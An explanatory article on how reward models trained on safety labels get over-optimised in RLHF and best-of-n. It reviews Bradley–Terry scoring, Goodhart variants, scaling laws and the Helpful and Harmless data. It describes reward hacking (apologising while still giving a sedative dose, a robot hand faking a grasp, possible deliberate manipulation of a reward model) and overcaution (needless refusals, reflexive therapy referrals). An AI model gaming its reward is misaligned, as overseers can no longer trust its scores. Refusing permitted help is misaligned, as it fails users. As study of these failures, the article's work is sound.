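# How reward models trained on safety labels are over-optimised in preference training

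## From safety labels to a trained model: the steps and the terms

Developers first train a large language model to continue passages from the web. At that stage, it may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer. Several further stages turn it into an assistant. In one of them, preference training, people or other models compare two answers to the same request and record which is better, and the developers then adjust the model to give more answers of the preferred kind. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Preference training on comparisons about harm is one way a model learns to refuse dangerous requests.

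Human judgements are slow and expensive to collect, and training needs one for every answer the assistant tries. Developers therefore fit a second network to predict the judgements and train the assistant to score well on its predictions. Over-optimisation occurs when this training goes on so long that the predicted judgements keep improving while the judgements humans would give stop improving or get worse.

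The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the three-step recipe in use around the release of ChatGPT: teach the model to follow instructions, fit a network to human preferences, then optimise the model against that network's scores. Leading models now go through many rounds of training, which combine preference training with reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics. Few safety questions have answers that a program can check, so learned scores still matter for safety.

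### From a judgement to a score

Suppose a user writes that the neighbour's dog barks all night and asks what to put in its food. The model produces two answers. Answer A suggests talking to the neighbour and, failing that, making a noise complaint. Answer B names a sedative and a dose. A labeller marks B as the more harmful of the two. That record is a safety label. (Some datasets instead mark a single answer as harmful or harmless.)

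*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, first gathered such labels. Workers hired online tried to provoke a model into harmful replies. At each turn they saw two answers and chose the more harmful one, largely using their own intuitions about what "harmful" meant. The first batch held 42,000 of these comparisons. Workers could record how strong each preference was, but the researchers discarded the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally, so a choice between two answers that differed only in rudeness could count as much as a choice between helping with a poisoning and refusing.

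Next comes the reward model, which Bai and colleagues call a preference model. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its reading of a prompt and an answer into one number, the score. The link between scores and labels is the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. If the two answers have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the chance that a judge prefers A is the logistic function of the difference:

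$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising a loss that adds up the negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to each choice. A pair with a two-point gap adds 0.13 to the loss if the network ranks it correctly and 2.13 if it ranks it wrongly.

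The formula uses only the difference between the two answers' scores. Lambert notes that adding ten to every score changes nothing, so a score of 3 has no meaning by itself and there is no zero below which an answer counts as unsafe. Even when both answers name a poison, the less bad one wins the comparison. Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, so one could also add a different constant for each prompt and still fit the labels equally well. The labels on the dog question therefore determine how its answers rank and by how much, but not how any of them compares with an answer about tax.

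### Two ways of optimising the score

The model that gives the answers is called the policy in reinforcement learning. It assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt. In the reinforcement learning step, the policy answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm changes the policy's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This repeats over many thousands of prompts. The score, when used this way, is called the proxy reward.

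Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The objective is then

$$\text{average score} \;-\; \beta \times \mathrm{KL}(\text{trained policy} \,\|\, \text{starting policy})$$

The KL divergence, measured in nats, is the average logarithm of how many times more likely each answer has become, taken over the answers the trained policy gives. A policy that answers exactly as before has a divergence of zero, and one that always gives an answer it used to give once in fifty tries has a divergence of log 50, or about 3.9 nats. The penalty is the divergence multiplied by β, which can be very small. Bai and colleagues set β to 0.001, and their policies typically stayed under 100 nats, so the penalty was less than a tenth of a point, and they thought it might be unnecessary.

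Best-of-n sampling is simpler than reinforcement learning. It leaves the policy's weights unchanged, draws n answers to the prompt, and keeps the one with the highest score. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measure how far this moves the answers from the original policy's by their KL divergence, using the exact formula log n − (n−1)/n nats. Sixteen draws give a divergence of 1.8 nats, and 60,000 draws give 10. They found that reinforcement learning needs a much larger divergence for the same improvement, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods.

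### Two gaps

People ordinarily conflate three things when they talk about a "safety score". True safety is whether an answer would contribute to harm. The label is what somebody recorded about the answer's safety. The score is what the reward model outputs for that answer.

The first gap is between the score and the label. The reward model is trained on a limited number of labelled pairs and predicts what labellers would have chosen on all the others, including kinds of answers that nobody has labelled yet. More data and a larger network should narrow this gap.

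The second gap is between the label and true safety. A third answer to the dog question might recommend a handful of raisins, which are poisonous to dogs, as a calming treat. A labeller who does not know this may well mark that answer as the harmless one, and a reward model that predicted labellers perfectly would make the same mistake.

Gao and colleagues name both sources of error. Their experiments, which measured how far a true objective falls as the proxy reward rises, cover only the first, because a large reward model (the gold reward) replaced the human judge and its judgements were correct by definition. Bai and colleagues give a rough indication of the second. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the workers on only about 63% of roughly 320 comparisons from the combined helpfulness and harmlessness data, where random choice would give 50%. This doesn't show which side was right, but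 they cannot both have been right where they disagreed. The largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did, possibly because a model fitted to many people's choices averages out some of their individual mistakes. If so, error from the first source can partly cancel error from the second.

Explanations of over-optimisation differ over which gap they blame. Some blame neither, and object to putting safety into a single learned score at all.

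### Goodhart's law and its four variants

The principle behind over-optimisation is older than language models. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart remarked, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". The familiar version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits this rewording to Keith Hoskin and its popularity to Marilyn Strathern, and notes that attempts to state the law formally are recent.

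Goodhart's law is too vague to help much in diagnosing failures, because a measure can fail as a target for several unrelated reasons. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four of them.

The regressional variant requires only noise in the score. If the score equals true safety plus random error, picking the highest score favours both safer answers and answers whose error happens to raise their score. Of sixteen answers to the dog question, the top-scoring one is probably among the safer ones, but less safe than its score suggests. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this as unavoidable wherever a measure is inexact. The effect is fairly mild, however. Gao and colleagues show that if safety and error are independent and both follow a bell curve, the real share of any gain in score equals the variance of true safety divided by the sum of the two variances.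 With equal variances, half the gain is real. Noise of this kind therefore never makes the answers worse on average as the score goes up.

A decline must have another cause, most likely the extremal variant. In this variant, the score tracks safety well enough among ordinary answers, but optimisation moves the policy towards answers where it no longer does. For example, answers with warnings may nearly always be the safer ones in the labelled data. The policy then ends up giving the sedative and its dose along with a dozen warnings, a kind of answer that no labeller ever saw, and the score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues expect this to account for most of the decline they measured.

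Causal failures come from acting on a feature that correlates with safety but does not cause it. People who decline to name a drug also tend to apologise for declining, so apologies go with safe labels. Training can then produce an answer that apologises but still names the drug. The apology is a cue, meaning a surface feature that accompanies safe labels without making an answer safe. Manheim and Garrabrant's definition requires an intervention that changes how answers are produced, so selecting among existing answers, as best-of-n does, cannot cause this kind of failure. Gao and colleagues use the term more loosely, for any selection on a correlated feature that brings no real improvement.

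The adversarial variant involves a second agent with aims of its own. A labeller who wants the model to give advice on poisoning could mark that advice harmless. The policy might also be the second agent, if it were capable enough to manipulate its reward model deliberately. Gao and colleagues did not think the models in their 2022 experiments were that capable, and they warned that their measurements might not extend to models that are.

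The four variants do not correspond to the two gaps, because noise can come from a labeller's careless click or from a badly fitted reward model, and a cue can mislead the labeller as easily as the reward model.

### A worked case with three answers

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives an example small enough to check by hand. A policy has three possible answers to a prompt. Their acceptabilities, meaning the probability that each is acceptable, are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The policy gives each of the first two with probability 0.49 and the third with probability 0.02, so average acceptability at the start is 0.743.

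The reward model's reward is 0.6 times the acceptability plus 0.4 times a spurious feature, on which the three answers score 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0. Their rewards are therefore 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the least acceptable answer gets the highest reward, by a margin of 0.02.

Before optimisation, this reward model would look good. Its rewards have a correlation of 0.88 with acceptability across the policy's answers. It also correctly ranks 92% of pairs of different answers drawn at random from the policy, because nearly every such pair consists of the first two answers. But always choosing the top-scoring answer lowers average acceptability to 0.4.

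Gans reports those two endpoints and also derives a standard result that determines what happens between them. Under a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(reward/β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one.

| Penalty β | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Mean reward | Mean acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 49.0% | 49.0% | 2.0% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
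| 0.1 | 77.1% | 19.0% | 3.8% | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.035 | 91.7% | 1.7% | 6.6% | 0.619 | 0.862 |
| 0.01 | 76.8% | 0.0% | 23.2% | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 31.0% | 0.0% | 69.0% | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| Approaching 0 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.640 | 0.400 |

Mean reward rises all the way down the table, but acceptability rises to about 0.86 and then falls below where it began. This happens because the reward model's margins differ in size. It correctly scores the first answer above the second by 0.14, which is enough to matter even under a fairly strong penalty. It wrongly scores the third above the first, but by only 0.02, and the third answer was rare to begin with. This mistake therefore has almost no effect until the penalty is very weak, when it determines the result.

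The same happens with best-of-n. The best of four draws has an average acceptability of 0.84, the best of sixteen 0.76, and the best of a hundred 0.47, because a hundred draws will usually include the third answer.

If the reward had equalled acceptability, more optimisation could only have helped, as Gans proves for the general case, and the policy would have ended at 0.9. The spurious feature causes all the damage. Gans describes this feature as something that the preference data reward, which would put the error in the labels. But the same rewards, and so the same numbers in the table, could also arise if the labellers judged all three answers correctly and the reward model misjudged the third because it had seen too few examples, since the third accounts for only one answer in fifty.

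## The view that the error lies in estimating the labels

If the labellers in Gans's example judged all three answers correctly, more labels would fix the error. With enough comparisons involving the third answer, the reward model would learn that labellers reject it, the wrong margin of 0.02 would reverse, and further optimisation would do no harm. According to this view, over-optimisation is generally an ordinary statistical problem of this kind. A reward model is an estimate from a finite sample, and optimisation selects for answers whose scores are too high. The damage should then depend on the number of labels, the size of the reward model and how far the policy has moved, all of which developers can measure and control.

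### Two halves of one dataset

Bai and colleagues tested for overfitting by splitting their combined helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons into two halves and fitting a reward model to each. They then trained policies against one reward model and scored them with the other. Both halves came from the same pool of workers judging the same kinds of conversation. If the two models scored a policy differently, the likely reason was that they had been trained on different examples.

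The two scores agreed closely until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. Then they diverged, and the held-out reward model gave the lower average score.

The experiment tested reward models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and the larger ones were more robust. Policies trained against small reward models eventually scored badly on the largest one. In a separate measurement on helpfulness comparisons, the reward models' accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of both the number of comparisons and the number of parameters. A tenfold increase in data raised accuracy about twice as much as a tenfold increase in parameters.

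Bai and colleagues did not consider the split-data test conclusive, because the two reward models could fail in the same way. A cue that had fooled the workers would raise both scores. The divergence between the scores is good evidence of estimation error, but their earlier agreement is weak evidence that the policy was really improving.

### Laws for the rise and the fall

The held-out reward model was only an estimate. Gao and colleagues avoided this problem by treating the scores of one reward model, the gold model, as the true reward. This model had 6 billion parameters and came from OpenAI's InstructGPT project. The researchers used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They kept a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a policy against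 each proxy and tracked its score from the gold model.

Their appendix gives an example of best-of-n using the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of ten answers, a proxy with 12 million parameters scored "A sponge" highest, with a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. Out of a hundred, it scored an answer about a tornado highest, with a proxy reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34.

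Single questions are erratic, but averages over many questions follow smooth curves. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and $R$ the average gain in gold reward. Gao and colleagues found

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where α and β take different values for the two methods. Roughly, α measures how fast the gold reward rises at first and β how strongly it bends back down. (This β has nothing to do with the strength of the KL penalty, which shares the letter.)

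Bai and colleagues had already noticed that reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. Their explanation was that a small change to a policy changes the average reward in proportion to the size of the change, but changes the KL divergence in proportion to the square of that size.

Each law has a single peak, where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), with height α²/(4β). At twice that distance, the gain is back to zero. Halving β doubles both the peak's height and its distance from the start.

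For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β log d − β. It reaches zero when log d = α/β − 1, so the peak lies at

$$d = \exp(\alpha/\beta - 1)$$

with height β exp(α/β − 1). The gain returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Because β sits inside an exponential, small improvements in it go a long way. Suppose α is 0.6 and β is 0.2. The gold reward then peaks at 55 nats, with a gain of 1.48. If a better reward model brings β down to 0.18, the peak moves out to 106 nats and the gain rises to 1.86.

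Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. When they extended the experiment to n = 60,000, the formula predicted the new results well, which suggests that it does more than describe the curves it was fitted to. The reinforcement learning formula has a known flaw. Its slope is infinite at the start, so it cannot be exactly right for very small amounts of training.

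Under best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the reward model. Under reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted every size, and β fell as the reward model grew. A developer could therefore measure a few small reward models and forecast where the peak would be for a larger one.

The amount of data had a less regular effect. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Above that, all of them improved, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Training on four times as many new comparisons helped, but repeating the same comparisons four times did not.

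Two further results fit the estimation view. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with equal error on held-out labels are equally robust to optimisation, regardless of model size or the amount of training data. They also found that a 6-billion-parameter policy did not exploit its reward model more than a 1.2-billion-parameter one. The larger policy gained less because it started from better answers, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly the same.

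### Why noise alone cannot cause the fall

When the gold reward and an independent error both follow a bell curve, the regressional formula puts the real share of any gain in score at

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}$$

The following figures apply it to best-of-n, with a gold reward whose variance is 1.

| Variance of error | Best of 16: gain in score | Best of 16: real gain | Best of 1,000: gain in score | Best of 1,000: real gain |
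|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.97 | 1.58 | 3.62 | 2.90 |
| 1 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 4.58 | 2.29 |
| 4 | 3.95 | 0.79 | 7.25 | 1.45 |

In the bottom row, the error has four times the variance of the gold reward, so four-fifths of every gain in score comes from error. The fraction that is real is always positive, so a higher score always means a higher expected gold reward, and the best of 1,000 is still better on average than the best of 16.

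The measured gold reward did fall, so there must be another cause. One possibility is that the error distribution breaks the assumptions, for instance by having heavy tails. Gao and colleagues mainly blame extremal failure, which they think produces the β term in their laws. They think noise makes α smaller than the corresponding slope of the proxy reward.

This reading is compatible with the view that the error lies in estimating the labels. A reward model misjudges strange answers because nobody has labelled any. β falls as reward models get larger, which suggests that larger models extrapolate better from the labels they have. By the same law, gathering fresh labels between rounds of training should also reduce the loss from β.

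### A penalty that acted like a stopping point

If the peak lies at a known distance, a developer can stop there instead of relying on a KL penalty. Gao and colleagues trained policies under several strengths of penalty and plotted the gold reward against the KL divergence, and the curves coincided. A strong penalty made the policy settle closer to the initial policy, but a policy trained with no penalty had the same gold reward when it passed that distance. The penalty raised the proxy reward at a given distance but not the gold reward, so it widened the gap between them. Gao and colleagues ran the rest of their reinforcement learning experiments without it.

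This finding is convenient for the estimation view because it reduces the control of over-optimisation to a single quantity, the distance travelled. But Leo Gao, answering questions online as leogao, wrote that it was sensitive to the training algorithm's settings and that the team had less confidence in it than in the paper's other results. One questioner pointed out that it could not hold for very good reward models. If the proxy were nearly identical to the gold model, anything that raised the proxy reward at a given distance would also have to raise the gold reward.

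### How much optimisation the labels can support

The 2022 laws tell a developer where the peak lies for a given reward model, but they contain no explicit term for the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. If M is the number of comparisons and K the KL budget in nats, the largest achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

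$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

The smaller of K and log M sets the limit. Once K exceeds log M, further optimisation does not help. More labels help only if the policy can move far enough to exploit them.

The theory behind this view uses a simple model with a very large stock of possible answers. Each answer has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and each suits a given prompt with probability p. A labeller compares M pairs of answers without knowing which prompt will come up. The policy then sees the prompt and the comparisons, and picks an answer. The probability p represents how well labels on some prompts carry over to others.

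The proof that the gain has an upper limit has two parts, one of which concerns the budget. A policy that ignores the comparisons earns the average reward, because its choices are independent of the rewards. A standard inequality limits how far an average can rise when a distribution moves by K nats. Here, it implies that the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive t. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

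The other part concerns the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and on average at most 2pM of these suit the prompt. The comparisons give no information about any other answer, so the policy cannot beat the best of those few. The highest of N draws from a bell curve lies, on average, at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean. Allowing for the chance that none of the compared answers is any good, the two parts together give

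$$\text{gain} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Suppose one answer in a hundred suits any given prompt, so p = 0.01. With 100,000 comparisons, about 2,000 of the compared answers are relevant, and the ceiling is 3.90 standard deviations. A million comparisons raise it by 14%, to 4.45. To benefit from the extra labels, the developer must also raise the KL budget from 7.6 to 9.9 nats, which under best-of-n means increasing the samples per prompt from about 5,400 to about 54,000. The error is therefore predictable, but removing it takes many more labels and samples.

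To show that a policy can get near the ceiling, Aouad and colleagues compare every pair of answers in a small set, which gives a complete ranking, and pick the highest-ranked answer that suits the prompt. This method comes within a factor of √2 of the ceiling when the number of relevant comparisons is very large, but it falls far short in the example. A hundred thousand comparisons are enough to rank 447 answers, of which four or five suit the prompt, and the best of those is only about one standard deviation above average. With a million comparisons, the best is about 1.7 standard deviations above average.

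The experiments are more encouraging. Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, adding prompts as they went. They applied best-of-n to 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 answers each, and recorded the highest gold reward that each proxy reached. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √log M accounted for 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80% for a line in √M and 57% for a line in M.

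A line in plain log M fit almost as well, at 99.0%, so the experiment does not distinguish between the two logarithmic forms for that proxy. For the larger proxies, statistical tests favoured the square root. The pattern also held when noisy labelling changed about a third of the labels, though the fits were somewhat looser. It held even though the gold rewards did not follow the bell curve that the theory assumes.

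The theory does not account for the fall in gold reward seen in over-optimisation. Its proof uses the best possible proxy, which is the expected gold reward given the comparisons. When there is little evidence about an answer, this proxy scores it close to the average, so a policy that raises the average proxy reward raises the average gold reward by the same amount. Past the limit, the gain levels off. An actual reward model can give an unfamiliar answer a high score without any evidence, and this causes the fall. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human labels, and with policies whose weights change in training, to later work.

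### Discounting uncertain scores

The contrast with the ideal estimator suggests lowering scores that rest on little evidence, which requires no new labels. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies this to best-of-n by subtracting the estimated uncertainty of each answer's score and keeping the answer with the highest remaining score. Over-optimisation occurs even in school mathematics, where anyone can check the answer. On a standard set of problems, the accuracy of the answers chosen by several reward models rose and then fell as n grew.

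A cruder way to find the uncertain scores is to train several reward models on the same labels and see where their scores differ. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports a test with reward models of 44 million parameters, label noise of 25% and a small KL penalty. With an ensemble, performance stayed near its best through 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, so there was no need to stop early. Like Bai and colleagues' split-data test, this method misses errors that all the models share.

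Another approach is to leave the scores unchanged and look for the best point to stop optimising. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the rise and fall of the true reward as inevitable for a broad class of methods that select among sampled answers, including best-of-n. It presents HedgeTune, an algorithm that finds the setting at which the true reward is highest.

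### Larger reward models and more data

Gao and colleagues trained their largest proxy, which had 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 comparisons. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained models with up to 72 billion parameters on up to 15 million comparisons, taken from votes on the question-and-answer site StackExchange. They tested the models on pairs in which the worse answer was well written but wrong, incomplete or off topic. At every model size, error on these tests fell with more data, following a power law.

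They also measured how far the models relied on length and formatting. Voters had some preference for longer answers, but the models' scores favoured length more strongly than the votes did. Early in training, a model predicted the vote correctly 82% of the time when the longer answer had won and 57% of the time when the shorter one had. With more data, accuracy stayed about level on the first kind of pair and kept improving on the second. So a cue can influence a reward model more than the labels justify, and the excess shrinks as the model is trained on more data. This is perhaps the best direct evidence for the estimation view.

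Wang and colleagues' results on safety are mixed. They also trained models of 7 and 72 billion parameters on three public sets of comparisons. The larger models mostly did better on two safety tests. On a third, a harmlessness test with labels mainly from GPT-4, the larger model scored lower than the smaller one for every training set. If estimation error were the only reason the model's judgements differed from the test's labels, adding parameters should not lower the score. The training labels and the test labels probably differ on what is harmless.

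In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) tested how the size of a reward model affects the policy it is used to train. Their reward models were language models that read two stories and picked the better one, and they used these judgements to train policies to write fiction. A gold model with 32 billion parameters, fitted to Reddit votes, rated the results. For reward models that gave a verdict without reasoning first, each doubling in size went with a gain of about 136 Elo points, equivalent to winning about 69% of comparisons. This figure summarises a small set of runs and is not a forecast, but the gains continued even when the reward model was larger than the policy.

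The same experiments suggest that a developer could not manage over-optimisation by watching the error on held-out labels. On a fixed set of stories, judges trained to reason before giving a verdict agreed with the gold model more often than other judges did, at every size, but the policies trained against them peaked lower in seven of eight matched comparisons. One reasoning judge produced a better policy when it was 79.2% accurate than after further training had raised its accuracy to 82.3%. This is still error in estimating the gold model's labels, but it occurs on the stories that the policy comes to write, and accuracy on a fixed set is a poor guide to it.

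### The limit of experiments with a gold model

Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that it leaves out the gap between the labels and what people want. They mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as though it had grasped a ball. More feedback from the same camera angle would have reinforced the trick. In the online discussion, leogao suggested that this gap may explain most of the difficulty of giving an AI system the right objective, and doubted that regularisation, which keeps a fitted model simple, could fully solve the problem when the data are wrong.

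The same limitation applies to Aouad and colleagues and to Raychev and colleagues, who also used gold models. In one of the story-writing runs, 94% of the outputs from the policy's highest-rated stage began with the same line. The gold model compared stories two at a time, which does not penalise a policy for reusing the same opening.

The gold model in the 2022 experiments also sometimes scored a wrong answer above a right one. When Gao and colleagues drew 30,000 samples for the sponge riddle, the proxy gave its highest score to an answer about a pothole. The gold model gave that answer a reward of 0.55, compared with 0.48 for the sponge. A proxy with unlimited data and no estimation error would therefore also have scored the pothole answer higher.

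## The view that the labels do not pin down safety

Wrong labels, such as those that favoured the pothole answer, are one reason to doubt that better estimation can fix over-optimisation. A stronger reason applies even if every label is right and the reward model predicts them all. Many scoring rules can fit the same labels but give different scores to kinds of answers that the labelled pairs leave out. More labels of the same kind would not show which rule tracks safety.

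### A score with two features

Suppose a score depends on only two features of an answer. Harm is 1 if the answer would contribute to harm and 0 otherwise. Refusal is 1 if the answer uses the language of declining and 0 otherwise. The score is

$$\text{score} = -a \cdot \text{harm} + b \cdot \text{refusal}$$

True safety depends on harm alone, so an ideal reward model would have b = 0.

Suppose every training pair contains a harmful answer that complies with the request and a harmless refusal. The harmful answer scores −a and the refusal scores b, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between them, a + b. If labellers prefer the refusal in 98.2% of these pairs, the best fit has a + b = 4, and any values of a and b that add up to 4 fit equally well. A million more such pairs would make the estimate of a + b more precise but would not determine a or b separately.

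The division matters once the policy gives other kinds of answers. If someone asks how to train their own dog to bark less, a helpful answer has neither feature and scores 0, while a refusal scores b. If the policy apologises but still names the sedative, the answer scores b − a.

| a | b | Refusal beats harmful answer | Refusal beats helpful answer to a harmless question | Real refusal beats harmful answer with an apology |
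|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 98% | 50% | 98% |
| 2 | 2 | 98% | 88% | 88% |
| 0.8 | 3.2 | 98% | 96% | 69% |
| 0 | 4 | 98% | 98% | 50% |

Only the first of the three percentage columns covers pairs that labellers saw. The second measures lost usefulness, since a needless refusal harms nobody, and the third measures lost safety. The reward model in the bottom row fits the labels perfectly but cannot distinguish a refusal from a poisoning recipe that opens with an apology.

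If both weights start at zero, training tends towards the even split. The two answers in each pair differ by one unit in each feature, so every pair raises a and b by the same amount. When both reach 2, a refusal beats a helpful answer to a harmless question with probability 0.88. If the network represents refusal twice as strongly as harm, b grows twice as fast and each unit of b adds twice as much to the score. Refusal then accounts for four-fifths of the total, as in the third row. This imbalance could easily arise, because an apology is easier to detect than a dangerous dose.

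A real reward model has many more features and starts from a language model that may already represent harm well. The algebra shows that the labels permit a large b, but finding its actual size requires tests on trained reward models.

### Which helpfulness comparisons would correct the score

Developers also collect comparisons about helpfulness, and some of these would determine b. If labellers compare the dog-training advice with a refusal and prefer the advice 88% of the time, b must be −2, which makes a 6. But most comparisons of two pasta recipes would not help, because neither recipe is harmful and neither refuses, so their scores are equal whatever a and b are.

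A network can also weight refusal differently for different prompts. It might learn b = −2 for questions about cooking and b = 2 for questions that mention poison, which would fit both kinds of data. Someone who asks which foods are poisonous to dogs would then get a refusal, unless someone had compared helpful answers with refusals on similar questions.

Bai and colleagues found signs of this in their own reward models. A model trained only on harmlessness comparisons did far worse than chance on helpfulness comparisons, and the reverse was also true. If harmlessness data carried no information about helpfulness, accuracy would have been close to 50%. A positive b would explain the lower figure, because the more helpful answer usually engages with the request. Reward models trained on a mixture did well on both kinds of comparison, especially the larger models. Bai and colleagues suggest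 that these models may first identify the kind of conversation and then score it accordingly.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, tested what happens when that shortcut fails. They used a version of Anthropic's data in which synthetic labels filled in the missing judgements, so every pair of answers was labelled for both helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained three designs of reward model on 30,000 comparisons and told each model which quality to judge. In one training set, as in the original data, answers to ordinary prompts were always judged for helpfulness and answers to provocative prompts for harmlessness. Models trained on this set were 64–68% accurate on new pairs that followed the same pattern, but only 54–55% accurate on mismatched pairs, where they had to judge the helpfulness of answers to provocative prompts or the harmlessness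 of answers to ordinary ones. When half the comparisons in a training set of the same size were mismatched, accuracy on mismatched pairs rose to 60–64%.

In milder cases, the estimation view has a good claim. Another of their experiments defined a reward as one-quarter truthfulness and three-quarters instruction-following, and varied how closely the two went together in the training pairs. When consistent labels come from a weighted sum like this, only pairs in which the two features favour different answers reveal the weights. If the differences follow a bell curve with correlation ρ, the share of such pairs is

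$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

The share of pairs where the features conflict is 28% at a correlation of 0.63, the correlation in the full dataset that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used. It falls to 14% at 0.9, 1.4% at 0.999 and zero at 1. As the correlation in training rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy on pairs where the features conflicted fell from 64.5% to 57.8%, while accuracy on pairs like those in training barely changed. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that enough labels would eventually determine the weights if the correlation is below 1, but no number of labels would do so at 1, as in the two-feature example.

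### Recommending therapy for any displeasure

Early in their project, Bai and colleagues noticed that many of their policies gave the same exaggerated responses to any remotely sensitive question. If a user expressed any displeasure, these policies recommended therapy or professional help.

To find the cause, Bai and colleagues followed one policy through training and scored its answers separately on the two kinds of prompt. They compared these scores with the same reward model's scores for the labelled answers. On provocative prompts, the policy's harmlessness score climbed into the upper tail of the labelled data, where examples were scarce. Its helpfulness score stayed within the usual range. They concluded that they had over-optimised harmlessness and probably under-optimised helpfulness.

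The scarcity of high-scoring examples suggests an estimation problem that more labels there could fix, but Bai and colleagues saw a difficulty. If a flat refusal is the least harmful answer, a policy can score very well just by recognising harmful requests and declining them. That is easier to learn than being helpful, and once the policy has learned it, more labels would improve it little.

They wanted the model to do something harder, which was to act as what they called a "hostage negotiator", explaining why a request was harmful and perhaps persuading the user to drop it. Their way of collecting labels made this very hard to learn. Each conversation continued from the answer that the worker had marked as more harmful, so conversations got worse as they went on. After the first turn, the data contained many comparisons between bad answers but hardly any sophisticated responses to harmful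 requests, so the reward model could learn little about good answers beyond what to avoid.

Fresh labels did not fill this gap either, because they were all about helpfulness. In the last phase of the project, Anthropic updated its models about once a week and gathered 22,000 new comparisons from them.

Training the policy on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem. For future work, Bai and colleagues recommended that workers choose the best answer instead of the worst. In early trials, however, workers who had to provoke harmful behaviour while choosing the least harmful answer sometimes got confused and picked the wrong one.

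### What the preferred answers contained

Anthropic published its comparisons as the Helpful and Harmless dataset, which other developers have used to train more than 200 models. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, read about 4,200 of the answers that counted as harmless because a worker had marked the alternative as more harmful. They did not question the workers' ideas of what was harmful. They sorted the answers by what each one did with the request:

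| Type of preferred answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Acceptable: declined for safety reasons, or explained the harm and gave advice | 11.8% |
| Failure to perform: nonsense, repetition or not understanding the question | 44.5% |
| Harmful, but less so than the alternative | 43.7% |

In one conversation, a user posing as a detective wanted to pin a murder on a homeless man. The preferred answer suggested choosing one of the detective's homeless friends instead. The rejected answer suggested accusing the man of an earlier killing as well.

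Most answers were classified by only one reader, and the boundaries between the categories are debatable. When Chehbouni and colleagues had 400 answers classified a second time, the two classifications agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.50 (0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). However, the overall share of answers in each category hardly changed.

The middle category suggests a problem that the two-feature example leaves out. Nearly four in five of the preferred answers that were not harmful were failures to perform, so safe labels went with confusion much more often than with considered refusal. A reward model could learn to give high scores to answers based on a misunderstanding of the question, and training on these labels would do little to make it score thoughtful refusals higher.

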